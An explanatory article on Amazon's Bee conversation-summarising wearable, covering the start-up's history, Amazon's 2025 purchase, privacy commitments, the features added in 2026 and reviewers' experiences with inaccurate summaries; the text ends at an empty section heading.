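# Amazon's Bee wearables, 2025–2026: from the purchase of a start-up to Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse

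## What Bee is and how it began

Bee is a small wearable device that turns its owner's conversations into written notes. Microphones in a wristband or clip pick up speech, software converts it to text, and an app on the owner's phone shows summaries, reminders and suggested tasks. A San Francisco start-up of the same name began selling the first model, Bee Pioneer, for $49.99 in 2025. Amazon agreed to buy the start-up in July 2025. On 15 October 2026, it announced two successors, Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*).

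Bee has a single button. According to Amazon's 2026 description, one press starts the capture of speech and another stops it, and a green light shows while the device is capturing. The app takes notes automatically. Suppose the wearer promises a colleague to send a contract by Friday. While the two talk, the app shows a running note of the subject. When the conversation ends, a language model (software that composes text after training on huge amounts of it) writes up the key points, the general mood and any tasks, and sending the contract goes on a to-do list. In the evening the app adds a summary of the whole day. Ethan Sutin, one of Bee's two founders, showed a reporter one of his daily summaries in January 2025. Android Authority's *I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025* (2025) describes a map of his trip that day from San Francisco to Las Vegas and a count of his seven conversations.

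The wearer can also ask questions of a chatbot that searches the accumulated record. In *Bee Here Now*, Siegler (2026) describes being charged by a hotel for a bar drink that Siegler had not ordered. The Bee had been on during the conversation with the bartender, and its account matched Siegler's memory.

That account was a summary, and much of the argument about Bee depends on distinguishing summaries from transcripts and audio. A transcript is a written record of the words, divided by speaker. A summary is a shorter text that a language model writes from the transcript, and it can omit things or include things nobody said. Bee keeps transcripts and summaries until the owner deletes them, but it does not keep audio. According to Bee's website, *Your personal wearable AI*, the software processes sound immediately and then deletes it. (Siegler mentions in passing that the device can also make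 recordings, which contradicts what both Bee and Amazon state.) An owner can therefore check a summary against the transcript, but has no audio to check the transcript against.

Amazon and Bee call this kind of product ambient AI, meaning AI that works in the background and offers help before anyone asks. The name Bee comes from the word "ambient". Sutin and his co-founder, Maria de Lourdes Zollo, demonstrated the idea in early 2025 on Latent Space's podcast *Bee AI*. Zollo sent Sutin a WhatsApp message asking for an Italian restaurant. Bee's software was monitoring Sutin's notifications, and it checked whether each one was important enough to raise and whether it could do anything about it. The message passed both tests, so the app offered to find a restaurant and reply. Sutin agreed, and a "cloud phone", an Android system on a remote server with access to his accounts, ran the search and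 sent Zollo a recommendation.

Alexa+, which is often mentioned alongside Bee, is Amazon's voice assistant Alexa rebuilt on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. GeekWire reported that Amazon brought Alexa+ to the web in January 2026 and gave its first update on Bee at the same time. Bee owners can now ask Alexa to read out the day's to-dos from Bee. Alexa+ responds to requests people make to it, while Bee works mostly from people's conversations with each other.

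### From a chat app to a wristband

Sutin first tried to build a personal AI in 2016 with Olabot, an app that asked users questions and built up a picture of them from the answers. He and his co-founder at the time joined Bot Camp, a programme that the investor Betaworks ran for six young chatbot companies. They shared an office there with Hugging Face, which was then a chat app for teenagers and is now a central platform for sharing open AI models. Olabot was less successful, because the language software of the day could not hold a convincing conversation and teaching the app about oneself by typing took effort. Zollo recalled on the podcast that some teenagers enjoyed talking about themselves, but most people did not want to spend the time.

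The company dropped personal AI and made Squad, an app for watching video together with friends. Zollo, who had worked with TikTok and online video, joined around the time of this change. Twitter bought Squad, and Zollo and Sutin both went to work there. Zollo says the products they launched included Twitter Spaces, a feature for live audio conversations. They left before Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022 and returned to Sutin's old idea shortly before ChatGPT appeared that November. ETCentric's *Amazon Buying Startup Bee, Maker of the Pioneer AI Bracelet* gives 2022 as the year Bee was incorporated. Its registered name was Bluush Inc. Zollo became chief executive and Sutin chief technology officer.

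Bee, too, began as an app. The founders moved to hardware because they wanted the software to learn about a person without asking that person to do anything, an aim that went back to Olabot. Sutin argued that a phone app could not do this because continuous listening would monopolise the phone's microphone, every call would interrupt it, and the owner would have to remember to switch it on again. Android Authority's reporter also gave battery drain as a reason. Bee did release an Apple Watch app, which worked, but calls interrupted that as well, and Apple gave outside developers little control over how the watch captures sound. According to Zollo, some people who started on the watch bought the band within days. The founders have a commercial interest in saying this, but the limits they describe are real features of Apple's software and explain why a company would make a separate device just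 for listening.

The first prototype also had a camera, but sound was a cheaper place to start. "As a startup, it was too expensive," Zollo said of the camera a year later, in The Star's *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI* (2026). Sutin gave technical reasons on the podcast. Sending images by radio uses most of a small device's power, so a camera that ran all day would need a large, heavy battery. A camera on the wrist captures little of interest, one on the chest often points the wrong way, and anything on the face has to look good enough to wear. Images would also have made the privacy problem harder.

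Bee's first audio device was a bulky round pendant. Many early users, women in particular, disliked it because it competed with necklaces, and they asked for a bracelet. An earlier version ran for about 35 hours on a charge. The company extended this to roughly a week after finding that people wanted to put the device on and forget about it. A workshop in Los Angeles made the first circuit boards quickly but at a high price, and production then moved to Taiwan.

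Bee closed a modest seed round, the first substantial investment in a start-up, of $7 million in July 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum* (2025) reports. Preqin's *Bee AI*, an entry in a database of private investments, lists Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, as the lead investor, alongside Greycroft, New Wave and Banana Capital. ETCentric, citing Bloomberg, puts the total at about $8.5 million, but the $7 million figure is better supported. The higher figure probably counts $1.5 million twice, because AI Engineer's *Bee, Amazon*, a conference organiser's profile of the company, states that the $7 million already included $1.5 million from earlier.

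### A cool market for AI gadgets

Bee reached the public after a bad year for AI devices. The Humane AI Pin was a badge that projected its display onto the wearer's palm with a laser. Sutin, who owned one, admired the engineering but found the pin too heavy and too hot, and its swappable batteries too fussy. Rabbit's R1, a $199 handheld assistant, drew wide attention at the January 2024 trade shows but disappointed buyers soon after. Both companies were trying to create a new hardware platform that would complement or replace the phone. Two pendants came closer to Bee's idea of a device that listens. Friend, a $99 artificial companion, shipped late. By October 2025 it had sold about 3,000 units and delivered 1,000 of them, according to Fortune. Its maker had raised about $7 million, roughly the same as Bee. Limitless, also $99, kept a record of conversations, and Meta later bought the company.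 Bee cost half as much as either pendant and a quarter as much as the R1, and it attempted far less than Humane or Rabbit. It had no screen, projector or camera, and anything the owner needed to look at appeared on the phone. Sutin expected phones to stay dominant for at least five years and saw no point in competing with them.

In January 2025 the founders took the device to CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. The smallest plot cost about $5,000 without a stand, and Sutin guessed that a stand people would notice would cost six figures, so they booked three days of meetings with journalists and suppliers instead. TechRadar's *I can’t decide if I love or hate this always-listening AI assistant* describes a cooler reception for AI wearables after Humane. Low expectations may have helped Bee. Android Authority's reporter expected another fiasco and left impressed, but dismissed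 the long version of Sutin's daily summary as "AI slop". Smithsonian Magazine named Bee one of the eight coolest inventions of the show and suggested that its more modest ambitions and lower price might win it a niche. Neither verdict is much evidence of Bee's accuracy, since the founders ran the demonstration on their own data.

By the time of the podcast, Sutin said, Bee was shipping more than 100 devices a day, with Texas and Florida the largest destinations. Many buyers were professionals who talk for a living, a group the founders had not designed for. One buyer had worn the device in job interviews and asked the chatbot afterwards how they had gone.

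### Bee Pioneer and what it cost

Pioneer is about the size and shape of a fitness tracker. It has one button and two microphones, which help to separate the wearer's voice from the surroundings, but no display or health sensors. The module pops out of its silicone strap and into a clip for a collar or belt, and it charges over a standard USB-C cable. The version that reviewers wore in early 2025 had no off switch. It captured speech by default, and pressing the button muted it. Holding the button down let the wearer ask the chatbot a question aloud. A red light came on when the microphones were off, although most people expect a red light to mean that a device is recording. The green light that Amazon describes shows that the microphones are on.

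The company advertised seven days of battery life, but a Latent Space host who wore a Bee daily charged it every three days, and The Verge's reviewer got between three and seven days, depending on how often she muted it.

At launch, Pioneer worked only with iPhones. The founders told Android Authority in January 2025 that Android support would follow within weeks, but The Verge's review still listed Pioneer as iPhone only about two months later. AI Engineer's profile, last checked in August 2026, mentions only iOS for Pioneer. It also lists a price of $49.99 and shipping only within the United States.

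It is unclear whether owners paid anything beyond that price. News coverage of Bee has given a subscription price of $19 a month, but on the podcast, the host who owned a Bee described it as a single $49 purchase with processing included, and Sutin explained how that was possible. In *Wearing a device that listens to everything you say and hear*, a newspaper column based on several weeks of use, Magid writes that the service was free and that Sutin and Zollo planned to introduce a subscription eventually. Android Authority also reports that a subscription was part of the business plan. On this evidence, the $19 fee was at most planned or introduced after these reviews, and early owners did not pay it. No start date is known for the fee, so no end date can be given either. The first paid plan with a known start date is Bee Pro, which launched with the new devices in October 2026.

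Several things made free processing less of a financial risk for Bee. Language models count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Sutin measured his own days at about 200,000 tokens. The price of running that many through a model had been falling fast. Bee also saved money by checking audio for speech before transcribing it, since most people spend most of the day not talking. Summaries could run on cheaper models. Only errands such as the restaurant search required a top model, and Sutin already planned to charge for those.

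### What the first reviewers found

Victoria Song of The Verge did the most thorough test before the sale, wearing a Pioneer for a month. Al-Sibai's *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You* recounts her review, and Digitpatrox's *Bee review* reprints it.

The device did best in meetings. When Song, a journalist in the New York area, took it to a demonstration of a machine that mixes make-up, the summary got the product's name wrong but had the main points right, along with prices she had already forgotten. That evening the app gave her an account of her day that she did not recognise. It said she had discussed a patient of hers in Louisiana who seemed to be harming someone, and had driven over rough ground with a friend while reminiscing about childhood. Song had been on a bus, where another passenger may have been talking about a patient, and the transcript of her dinner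 with the friend contained no childhood memories. The software had also mixed up Song, her friend and their waiter. It proposed five tasks that day, of which one was useful and another was to check on the patient urgently.

Song also had trouble with disconnecting and muting the Bee. She believed she had disconnected it before handing it to a photographer, but later found transcripts of the photographer's private conversation in her app. The app also listed a "fact" about her dislike of a German sausage, although she remembered muting the Bee throughout the only conversation in which she had mentioned it. She could not tell whether the device or her memory was at fault. This is awkward for a product that people buy because they do not trust their memories, since the app relied on her to confirm or reject its facts and she had only her memory to judge them by.

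Magid, who wore a Bee for several weeks, had a better experience. Most of the facts in the app were correct, including some about health and money that must have come up in conversation, and he found the daily summaries interesting enough to enjoy using the device. He still called the level of detail "creepy". Sutin told him that people with memory problems, some of them after a stroke, had written to say the device helped them. The reviewers' surroundings may explain part of the difference between the two reviews. Song was on a bus and in a restaurant on her worst day, and Sutin had named restaurants as an example of real places that are much harder for the device than a quiet studio.

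Both reviewers found that Bee confused broadcasts with their own lives. Magid's Bee mistook television dialogue for personal conversation a few times. After an episode of *Abbott Elementary*, a comedy about teachers in Philadelphia, Song's app suggested that she watch for news of a transit strike that might keep her students from getting to school. It also inferred from Kendrick Lamar's song "tv off" that she had an acquaintance named Kendra Montesha who liked mustard and turning off televisions.

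Sutin's description of the software on the podcast makes these mistakes fairly easy to understand. The system first detects whether there is a voice. It transcribes the speech live, and a larger model processes it again later. It tries to identify the speakers, splits the day into separate conversations, and passes each finished conversation to a language model to summarise. As he described them, none of these steps tests whether a voice comes from someone in the room or from a loudspeaker, so an actor's voice passes the first check. The transcript mostly lacks the clues that a human listener would use, such as background music or a studio audience. The summarising model receives this dialogue with instructions to concentrate on the wearer, and this is probably where an actor's worry about a strike becomes the wearer's. The error can then spread into the to-do list and the stored facts, and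 the chatbot draws on both.

Zollo told Song that the company was working on "liveness detection", an update to distinguish live speech from broadcasts, and Sutin also promised Magid a fix. In the meantime, Song used headphones or muted the device whenever the television was on. The update would filter out recorded audio such as Kendrick Lamar's, but not the talk on the bus about the patient in Louisiana, if it came from a real passenger a few seats away. To exclude that, the software would have to distinguish people taking part in a conversation from those nearby, or else discard every voice except the wearer's. Android Authority reported that Bee already had a setting for the second option, whereas Sutin told Magid it was still in development. The founders acknowledged at CES that removing other voices leaves only one side of each conversation in the record.

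## Amazon's purchase of Bee in 2025

Zollo announced the sale on LinkedIn on 22 July 2025, a few months after the first reviews of Pioneer, and the news also appeared on Bee's website. Engadget's *Amazon is acquiring an AI wearable that listens to everything you do* credits TechCrunch with the first report. Amazon confirmed the purchase the same day. A spokesperson told Retail Dive that the two sides had signed the deal but not closed it, so Bee was still a separate company.

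Amazon did not give a price and told Engadget that the terms were confidential. American companies generally have to publish the price of a purchase only when it is large enough to matter to their shareholders, and this one almost certainly was not. Bee had raised $7 million a year earlier, which gives some idea of its size but not of what Amazon paid. Two months before the Bee deal, OpenAI had bought io, the hardware start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. *Amazon to buy startup focused on AI wearables* (Bensinger, 2025) mentions both deals, but io's price is no guide to Bee's, because OpenAI was paying for a famous designer and a device that io had not yet shown to anyone, while Bee had a $50 wristband on sale.

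At the CES show in January 2026, Amazon (2026) called Bee the newest addition to its Devices & Services business, and a post from Bee on Amazon's website that month dated the move to "last year". The sale therefore closed between late July and the end of December 2025, but the exact date is unclear.

### Panay's group and the Bee team

TheFly's *AI device maker Bee acquired by Amazon* quotes at length from Zollo's LinkedIn post, in which she thanked Panos Panay and Nick Komorous for "championing our vision and guiding us through this journey". Panay was the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's devices and services. Zollo did not explain in the post what Komorous did. Bensinger took the thanks to Panay as a sign that Bee would join Panay's group, and pointed out that much of Amazon's AI development happens in its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services. Amazon's wording at CES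 shows that Bee did join Panay's group, which sells gadgets to consumers.

Amazon offered every Bee employee a job. It would not say how many there were, but *Amazon Is Acquiring Bee, an AI Wearable Startup* (Shibu, 2025) reported that LinkedIn listed the company as having between two and ten employees. Retail Dive contrasted the offers with Amazon's layoffs that year in its North American retail and bookselling businesses. A month before the deal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned employees that AI would probably lead to further cuts.

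The number of Bee employees who accepted is not public, but both founders stayed. In August 2026, AI Engineer still listed Zollo as Bee's chief executive and Sutin as its chief technology officer. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president responsible for Alexa and Echo, praised "Maria and her team" in remarks quoted by the Apple news site MacDailyNews in January 2026. He also said that Bee was "certainly an Amazon device and service at this point", so the founders' titles are not evidence that Bee is independent.

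### What Amazon got, and why it wanted it

Bee's team was so small that the product was probably worth more to Amazon than the staff. Customers already had Pioneer, and Shibu reports that demand had put it on back order and that it could understand 40 languages. With the owner's permission, the software also drew on emails, contacts, location, photos and calendar entries, according to Retail Systems' *Amazon to acquire AI startup Bee*. Amazon could have built all this itself, but it would have had to repeat the trial and error that had led Bee to its wristband.

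Bee also had users, though neither company said how many. Earlier in the year, Sutin said Bee was selling a little over 100 devices a day, or about 3,000 a month. Even if sales had doubled by July, they would have been tiny compared with the tens of millions of Alexa+ customers Amazon counted by the following January. The users mattered more as evidence that some thousands of people would pay for a device that listens to their conversations, at a time when most AI gadgets were failing.

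Zollo gave the only reason that either company offered for the deal on the day it was announced. She wrote that Amazon would help Bee bring "truly personal, agentic AI to even more customers". Agentic AI is software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Amazon's spokeswoman would not discuss the company's reasons, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Amazon Moves Into AI Wearables With Bee Deal*.

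Bee gave a fuller explanation in its January 2026 post on Amazon's website. The founders had never imagined ending up at Amazon, Bee wrote, but had come to think that their plans needed a partner with scale and deep expertise. Bee added that Amazon could reach customers through products they already used at home, and described Bee and Alexa as "natural complements". This is the seller's account, written after the sale and published by the buyer. It explains why a start-up with $7 million would want Amazon better than it explains why Amazon would want the start-up. When asked about the plans that month, Rausch invited people to imagine them and to "stay tuned".

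Reporters had to guess at Amazon's plans for Bee, and most expected a link with Alexa. TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before* argued that Alexa had mostly been confined to the home, and that Bee let Amazon take its AI into conversations and routines elsewhere. Retail Systems suggested that Bee's technology might appear in future Alexa devices. Oreskovic (2025), in *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable*, placed Bee in a line of gadget start-ups that Amazon had bought, including the doorbell maker Ring and the home networking company Eero, and saw "interesting possibilities" in combining it with the new Alexa. GeekWire was more cautious and wrote that Amazon's plans for Bee were unclear. Later events support the expected link with Alexa, since Bee's own post pairs the two products and the executive who spoke for Bee in January was the one who ran Alexa.

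SiliconANGLE attributed the purchase to competition. Meta had recently put $3.5 billion into EssilorLuxottica, its smart-glasses partner, and OpenAI had just bought io. Competition helps explain why Amazon wanted a wearable in the summer of 2025, but not why it chose Bee.

Jassy had long favoured subscriptions as a source of recurring revenue, and Retail Dive expected Bee's plans for one to advance faster under Amazon. Subscription revenue is a weak explanation for the purchase at any scale Bee had reached. Amazon's subscriptions brought in $11.7 billion in its most recent quarter. If 100,000 people had paid Bee the reported fee of $19 a month, they would have generated about $23 million in a year, or a fifth of one per cent of Amazon's subscription revenue for that quarter.

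The most sensitive theory about the purchase was that Amazon wanted Bee's data. According to PYMNTS, The Wall Street Journal observed that companies can use such data to train AI models and make them more helpful. PYMNTS added that AI wearables might offer merchants a "potential goldmine" of information about what consumers are doing, which they could use for targeted marketing. Nobody produced evidence that Amazon bought Bee for this reason, and Bee's stated policies at the time ruled out at least some of these uses. But Amazon had declined to give any reason for the purchase, and reporters had grounds to ask whether it would keep those policies after the sale.

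### Halo, the wristband Amazon had closed

Amazon's earlier wristband, Halo, was a health tracker launched in August 2020 that measured its wearer's activity, sleep and body fat. SiliconANGLE compares it to a Fitbit and says it never made much of an impact. In April 2023 Amazon announced that it would stop supporting Halo that July. PYMNTS attributes the decision to a refocusing of the business, while Retail Systems places it among broader cuts to experimental hardware in the devices unit. The two accounts are compatible, and both suggest that Halo was not earning enough to be spared when Amazon looked for savings.

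The Bee deal returned Amazon to the wrist. Retail Systems and EMARKETER's *Amazon's pending Bee acquisition signals return to AI wearables* both called it a return to wearables, but Amazon had never left, because it still sold Echo Frames, glasses with Alexa built in. Halo collected body measurements, as many other trackers did, while Pioneer had no health sensors and collected speech, which put it in a market with far fewer competitors. Pioneer cost $49.99, so a buyer who was merely curious risked little money.

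Halo's shutdown is relevant to anyone who buys a Bee. EMARKETER, citing CNBC, reports that Amazon "bricked" the devices, meaning that they stopped working altogether. Owners had about three months' warning. Pioneer could become useless in the same way, because it relies on remote computers to turn speech into notes.

### The privacy questions of that week

SiliconANGLE and The Independent (*Amazon buys AI wristband that listens to everything you say*) asked whether Amazon would keep Bee's privacy rules, especially the rule against storing audio. Amazon responded in general terms. Spokesperson Alexandra Miller told Retail Systems that Amazon designs its products to protect customers' privacy and security, and that "this approach would of course apply to Bee". The Wall Street Journal heard that the controls on Amazon's other products would also apply to Bee. In a statement that SiliconANGLE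 quoted from WinBuzzer, Amazon called itself a "strong steward of customer data" and said it had never been in the business of selling personal information to third parties.

Bensinger pointed out that Pioneer transcribed unless the owner muted it. Amazon answered that it would work with Bee to give users more control. The concession was vague, but by January 2026 owners had to press the button to start capturing.

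SiliconANGLE pointed out that none of these answers contained a promise not to store audio. A company can protect recordings, give customers controls over them and never sell them, and still keep them. Amazon's record with its other products also raised concerns. Engadget recalled that Amazon employees had reviewed conversations recorded by Alexa, including some it had captured by accident. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* adds that Amazon let customers opt out of this review only after a backlash, and that in 2025 it removed an Echo setting that had kept voice recordings out of the cloud. Shibu brought up Ring cameras. In 2022 Amazon gave police videos from these cameras without a warrant or the owners' consent, and in 2023 Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that Ring employees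 could watch customers' footage.

These cases all involved recordings, but they are a fair guide to the risk even if Bee keeps no audio. A transcript of a private conversation reveals nearly as much as a recording would, and an employee or police officer with access to a Bee account could search it far more easily.

Oreskovic asked about the other people in the room. Some states have all-party consent laws, which allow a private conversation to be recorded only if everyone in it agrees. Shibu counts eleven such states, including California, where Bee was based, and Florida, which Sutin had named as one of the two largest destinations for his devices. In its replies that week, Amazon referred to "customers" and their control over their experience. It offered nothing for bystanders, the people whose speech the device captures but who do not use it, although Bee had a plan for them.

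### What Bee had promised

Bee made more specific commitments than Amazon did. The table shows their status in the week of the sale, as reported by SiliconANGLE, The Independent, Shibu and GeekWire.

| Subject | Bee's position in July 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Bee processes speech as it arrives, deletes the audio immediately and stores none of it | In force |
| Training AI models | Bee does not use audio for training; its website extended this to all user data | In force |
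| Selling data | Bee does not sell user data | In force |
| Deletion | Bee stores what it learns about users, who can delete all of their data at any time | In force |
| Bystanders | Bee will capture only the voices of people who have agreed aloud | Planned |
| Topics and places | Bee will stop capturing at limits the user sets, such as the bedroom door | Planned |
| Place of processing | AI models will run on the device, not in the cloud | In testing |

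Bee's promise about training was reported in two versions. SiliconANGLE and Shibu described a policy that covered audio recordings. Bee could easily keep this promise, since it said it had no recordings to train on. The Independent reported a broader promise from Bee's website that none of the data was used for training. That would also cover transcripts and summaries, the kind of text developers use to train language models. The same website described making Bee smarter without access to "your raw personal data" as a goal rather than a commitment.

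The promise not to sell data also did not cover sharing it with advertisers. BGR examined Bee's privacy notice as it stood in September 2025. In it, Bee said that it had not "sold" personal information in the previous twelve months, a period that included the week of the announcement. But Bee also said that it had "shared" limited data with outside advertisers to make advertisements more relevant and measure their effectiveness. BGR does not say what the data were, and nothing suggests that they included conversations. A customer who read only the website would not have expected advertisers to receive any data.

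The notice also allowed Bee to share data with affiliated companies, outside providers of AI services, and any buyer of the business. Amazon could therefore acquire users' records along with the company, despite a promise not to sell their data. Users who objected could delete their data before the deal closed, but Amazon had not told them the closing date.

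## Bee's first year inside Amazon

Bee's team of eight officially joined Amazon in September 2025, according to a Bloomberg interview at CES the following January, republished by The Star. The sale therefore probably closed that month or shortly before, about two months after Zollo announced it. Amazon kept selling Pioneer at the same price and released no new Bee hardware for the next year. The team worked on software instead, adding features to the devices customers already owned.

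Bee's founders attended CES in January 2025 without a stand. A year later, Amazon presented Bee at the show alongside Fire TV, Ring cameras and Alexa+. By then Bee had more competition. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* (2026) describes a show full of AI wearables meant to listen, summarise and remember. One of them, Looki's L1, offered much the same memory and automatic follow-ups as Bee but added a camera. Another start-up, Plaud, already sold small clip-on recorders for a similar purpose. A device that only wrote up conversations no longer stood out, so what Bee's software did with the notes mattered more.

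Zollo's post on Amazon's website that week described four additions: Voice Notes, Actions, Daily Insights and Templates. GeekWire reported that Bee had shipped all four in 90 days, which would mean the first reached owners around October 2025. The post's wording supports that claim for only three of the four.

### The four features

Voice Notes is the simplest feature. The wearer presses the button and speaks, and the app saves the thought for later. Amazon gives the example of an idea that comes to someone on a walk. Bee adds these notes to what it has learned about the wearer from conversations. Recording a note takes more effort than letting Bee listen silently, but far less than typing answers into Olabot did. The feature is also useful when the wearer is alone, so it avoids the problem of recording other people.

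Actions connects Bee to the owner's email and calendar. Pioneer could already create a to-do item when the wearer promised, for example, to send a colleague a contract by Friday. With Actions, Bee can also draft the email and, if the two agree to discuss the contract on Monday, create the calendar invitation. Zollo told Bloomberg that owners could connect Gmail and their calendar in the app, and that Bee would then "basically follow up the conversations".

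This feature is more modest than the restaurant search the founders had demonstrated in early 2025. Drafting an email takes one connected account and a short piece of writing, while searching for a restaurant means operating a third-party app or website, where more can go wrong. Many people also follow up meetings with emails and calendar invitations, and the first reviewers had found Bee most useful in meetings.

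Amazon did not make clear how much Actions does without the owner's approval. The post describes Bee drafting the email, creating the invitation and then handling the matter for the owner, which could mean sending the message or only preparing it. In the restaurant demonstration, Sutin had to agree before the search began. Approval matters because Bee makes mistakes. Song's app had once added an urgent reminder to her to-do list to check on a patient she did not have. She could delete the reminder, but an email about the patient would have gone to someone else.

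Daily Insights looks for patterns over weeks or months. It reports trends in the owner's mood, changes in relationships and recurring subjects, and recommends personal goals based on them. Zollo's examples include promises made on Mondays and dropped by Friday, and how a person tends to respond under stress. Bee draws on conversations, emails, calendar entries and data from HealthKit, Apple's system for sharing health measurements between apps.

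The Star compares the mood tracking with Halo, Amazon's discontinued wristband, which could also detect a speaker's mood. Bee has less data for tracking mood over long periods because it doesn't store audio. A trend over several weeks has to come from transcripts, summaries and any notes on mood that the software made at the time. A transcript alone doesn't show whether someone said "fine" tiredly or cheerfully.

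Templates automatically changes the format of a summary to suit the occasion, turning a student's lecture into a study plan or a salesperson's client meeting into a list of next steps. Of the four features, it infers the least about the owner, because it rearranges the content of a single conversation.

Templates was probably the only one of Bee's four new features that had not shipped by CES. Engadget's *Bee has been busy since its acquisition by Amazon last year* (2026) and GeekWire both count four shipped updates. Amazon's post lists Templates among the shipped updates but uses the future tense for this feature alone, which "will deliver" tailored summaries. The post also refers to "several" updates, where GeekWire reported four. The Star and BGR both listed Bee's new features that winter and left Templates out. Most likely, Bee announced four features when three were ready. Amazon gave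 no date for the fourth.

Amazon listed Actions as shipped. T3 described it as still on the way, but T3 was relying on the Bloomberg interview, in which Zollo spoke of Actions in the present tense and Bloomberg called the feature recent. Owners could therefore use Voice Notes, Actions and Daily Insights in January 2026, and were probably still waiting for Templates.

### From recording conversations to interpreting the wearer

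Zollo told Bloomberg that the team wanted to make Bee more proactive, and T3 contrasted this with a device that was "just reflective". The change was smaller than that contrast implies, because Pioneer's app had suggested tasks and collected "facts" about its owner from the start. The new features let the software prepare messages to other people and draw conclusions from months of material, whereas before it had mostly used one conversation or one day.

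Zollo said the company was following its customers. Many, she said, had bought Bee for work or school, to get through meetings and lectures without taking notes. The company then noticed people using it in their private lives and asking it broader questions, such as how to communicate better, which promises they had forgotten and where their time went. This fits Sutin's account a year earlier of the buyer who asked the chatbot how his job interviews had gone. But Zollo was introducing a feature designed to answer such questions, and she did not say how many customers asked them. Her account is good evidence that some owners wanted this, but it does not show that most did.

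The question about time shows a problem with the whole idea, which is that Bee can describe only the hours it captures. Since the purchase, users have had to press the button to start capturing, and BGR reports that Bee stops automatically after 15 minutes of silence. Someone who turns it on for meetings but forgets to at home will get an account of their time that is mostly meetings. Calendar entries and emails fill some of the gaps, but for many people these are also mostly about work. Engadget's reporter pointed out that most of the new features would presumably be more useful to someone who recorded constantly.

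The founders had rejected a phone app partly because owners would have to remember to switch it back on. The button and the 15-minute limit bring back some of that burden, but they also give owners more control and spare other people some unwanted recording. Bee cannot offer both full control over recording and a complete record of someone's life. During the year it moved towards control, while adding features that work best with a complete record.

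Interpretations are also harder to check than records. Siegler could check Bee's summary of the disputed bar order against the transcript, but if Bee reports that a friendship is cooling, no line in the transcript can confirm it. The owner has to decide whether the pattern is real, which is hard to do without having noticed it independently. Daily Insights is meant to find patterns that people would never see themselves, and Zollo presents this as its benefit.

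Using weeks of material should make a single misheard remark matter less, but recurring errors will not average out in the same way. If Bee still mistakes television for conversation, a person who watches a hospital drama every evening will keep supplying the same false evidence. The features Zollo announced at CES did not include the fix the founders had promised for this.

In its post, Amazon compares Daily Insights to "a coach who actually knows their life". Bloomberg asked Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, about reports of people forming unhealthily close bonds with AI. Rausch replied that the company had to be responsible and that it had employed teams for responsible AI, trust and privacy for a decade. He added that people had confided in Alexa and looked to it for support for as long as it had existed. That experience is relevant but only partly comparable, because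 the older Alexa mostly answered what people chose to ask it, while Daily Insights offers unprompted opinions on its owner's feelings and relationships, based on the owner's conversations with other people.

### Tests of Pioneer in 2026

TechCrunch's May 2026 review found, as Song had a year earlier, that Bee summarised meetings well. But its transcripts were messy, with passages missing and speakers' names that needed correcting.

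A poor transcript can still yield a good summary, because people in meetings repeat themselves and a language model can usually work out the main points from the parts that were transcribed correctly. But it cannot recover a detail that was said once and never transcribed, such as a price or a date, and the owner has no audio to check. Naming the wrong speaker has also become a more serious error since Bee began proposing actions. If a colleague offers to book a room and the transcript attributes the offer to the wearer, the booking ends up on the wearer's to-do list, and Bee may draft an email about it. Anyone relying on Actions therefore needs to check the names first, which reduces the time the feature saves.

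*AI devices that see, listen and record*, a CNN report in which Eadicicco describes wearing AI devices for several months in 2026, gives the fullest account of Bee outside meetings. She tried Pioneer, Meta's Ray-Ban glasses and Plaud's NotePin S at the office, on work trips, on holiday and with friends. The manufacturers supplied all three. She found Pioneer helpful at networking events, where wearing it felt more natural than holding out a phone to record, and the app suggested a person she should contact afterwards. She asked people's permission before recording them.

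At a board game night, Eadicicco mentioned that she would be moving to a new apartment in the autumn. When she next opened the app, it reminded her to book movers for October, which she found useful. It also told her that the move seemed to be making her anxious about "stability" and her "sense of home", and suggested photographing a favourite corner of her current apartment to take with her. She had not felt anxious about the move or meant to suggest that she was.

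Both pieces of advice came from the same remark by Eadicicco, and they show that Bee is better at inferring practical needs than feelings. People who move house generally need movers, so the reminder was sensible whatever her mood. The advice about anxiety depended on a guess about how she felt. Many people find moving stressful, and a language model trained on a lot of writing about moving may well produce that association whether or not the person feels that way. Better transcription and speaker identification could fix the mix-ups of 2025, but they would not have prevented this error, because the software apparently had the right person and the right facts.

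Amazon told Eadicicco that Bee's insights can be less precise early on, when it has little context, and that owners can mark them as inaccurate to improve later ones. A spokesperson added that the company was "constantly refining how Grow works". Grow appears to be the app's name for the feature that offers this kind of personal advice.

The explanation is plausible in her case, because the devices were often in a drawer or at the bottom of her backpack, so Bee had recorded only fragments of her life. She left them there because, although she was used to asking for permission to record interviews as a journalist, it felt strange to ask friends at a game night or a colleague in a private meeting. According to Amazon, Bee needs more of those conversations before its personal advice improves. An owner with the same scruples would get the benefits at work but might never record enough elsewhere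 for the personal advice to become reliable.

Eadicicco's experience also suggests that Bee's distinctive features contributed little to its success at work. She found Plaud's recorder, which she clipped to her shirt, just as helpful at networking events. In her test, Bee's distinguishing feature was its personal advice, which went wrong.

Other users were more enthusiastic. Quinn, a self-described sceptic who had not expected much from Amazon's AI products, called Bee "distressingly, upsettingly good" in *Skeptic's hands-on review*. His scepticism gives the praise some weight, but he was judging how useful the device felt, and a person can find Bee very useful even when it makes regular mistakes, as Magid had the year before.

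The 2025 and 2026 tests are fairly consistent about how Pioneer performs in meetings but much less conclusive about Daily Insights. One journalist's game night cannot show how often the personal advice is wrong. Measuring that would require many owners to wear the device for months and judge each insight as it arrived, and neither Amazon nor Bee has published such a study.

### The limits that remained

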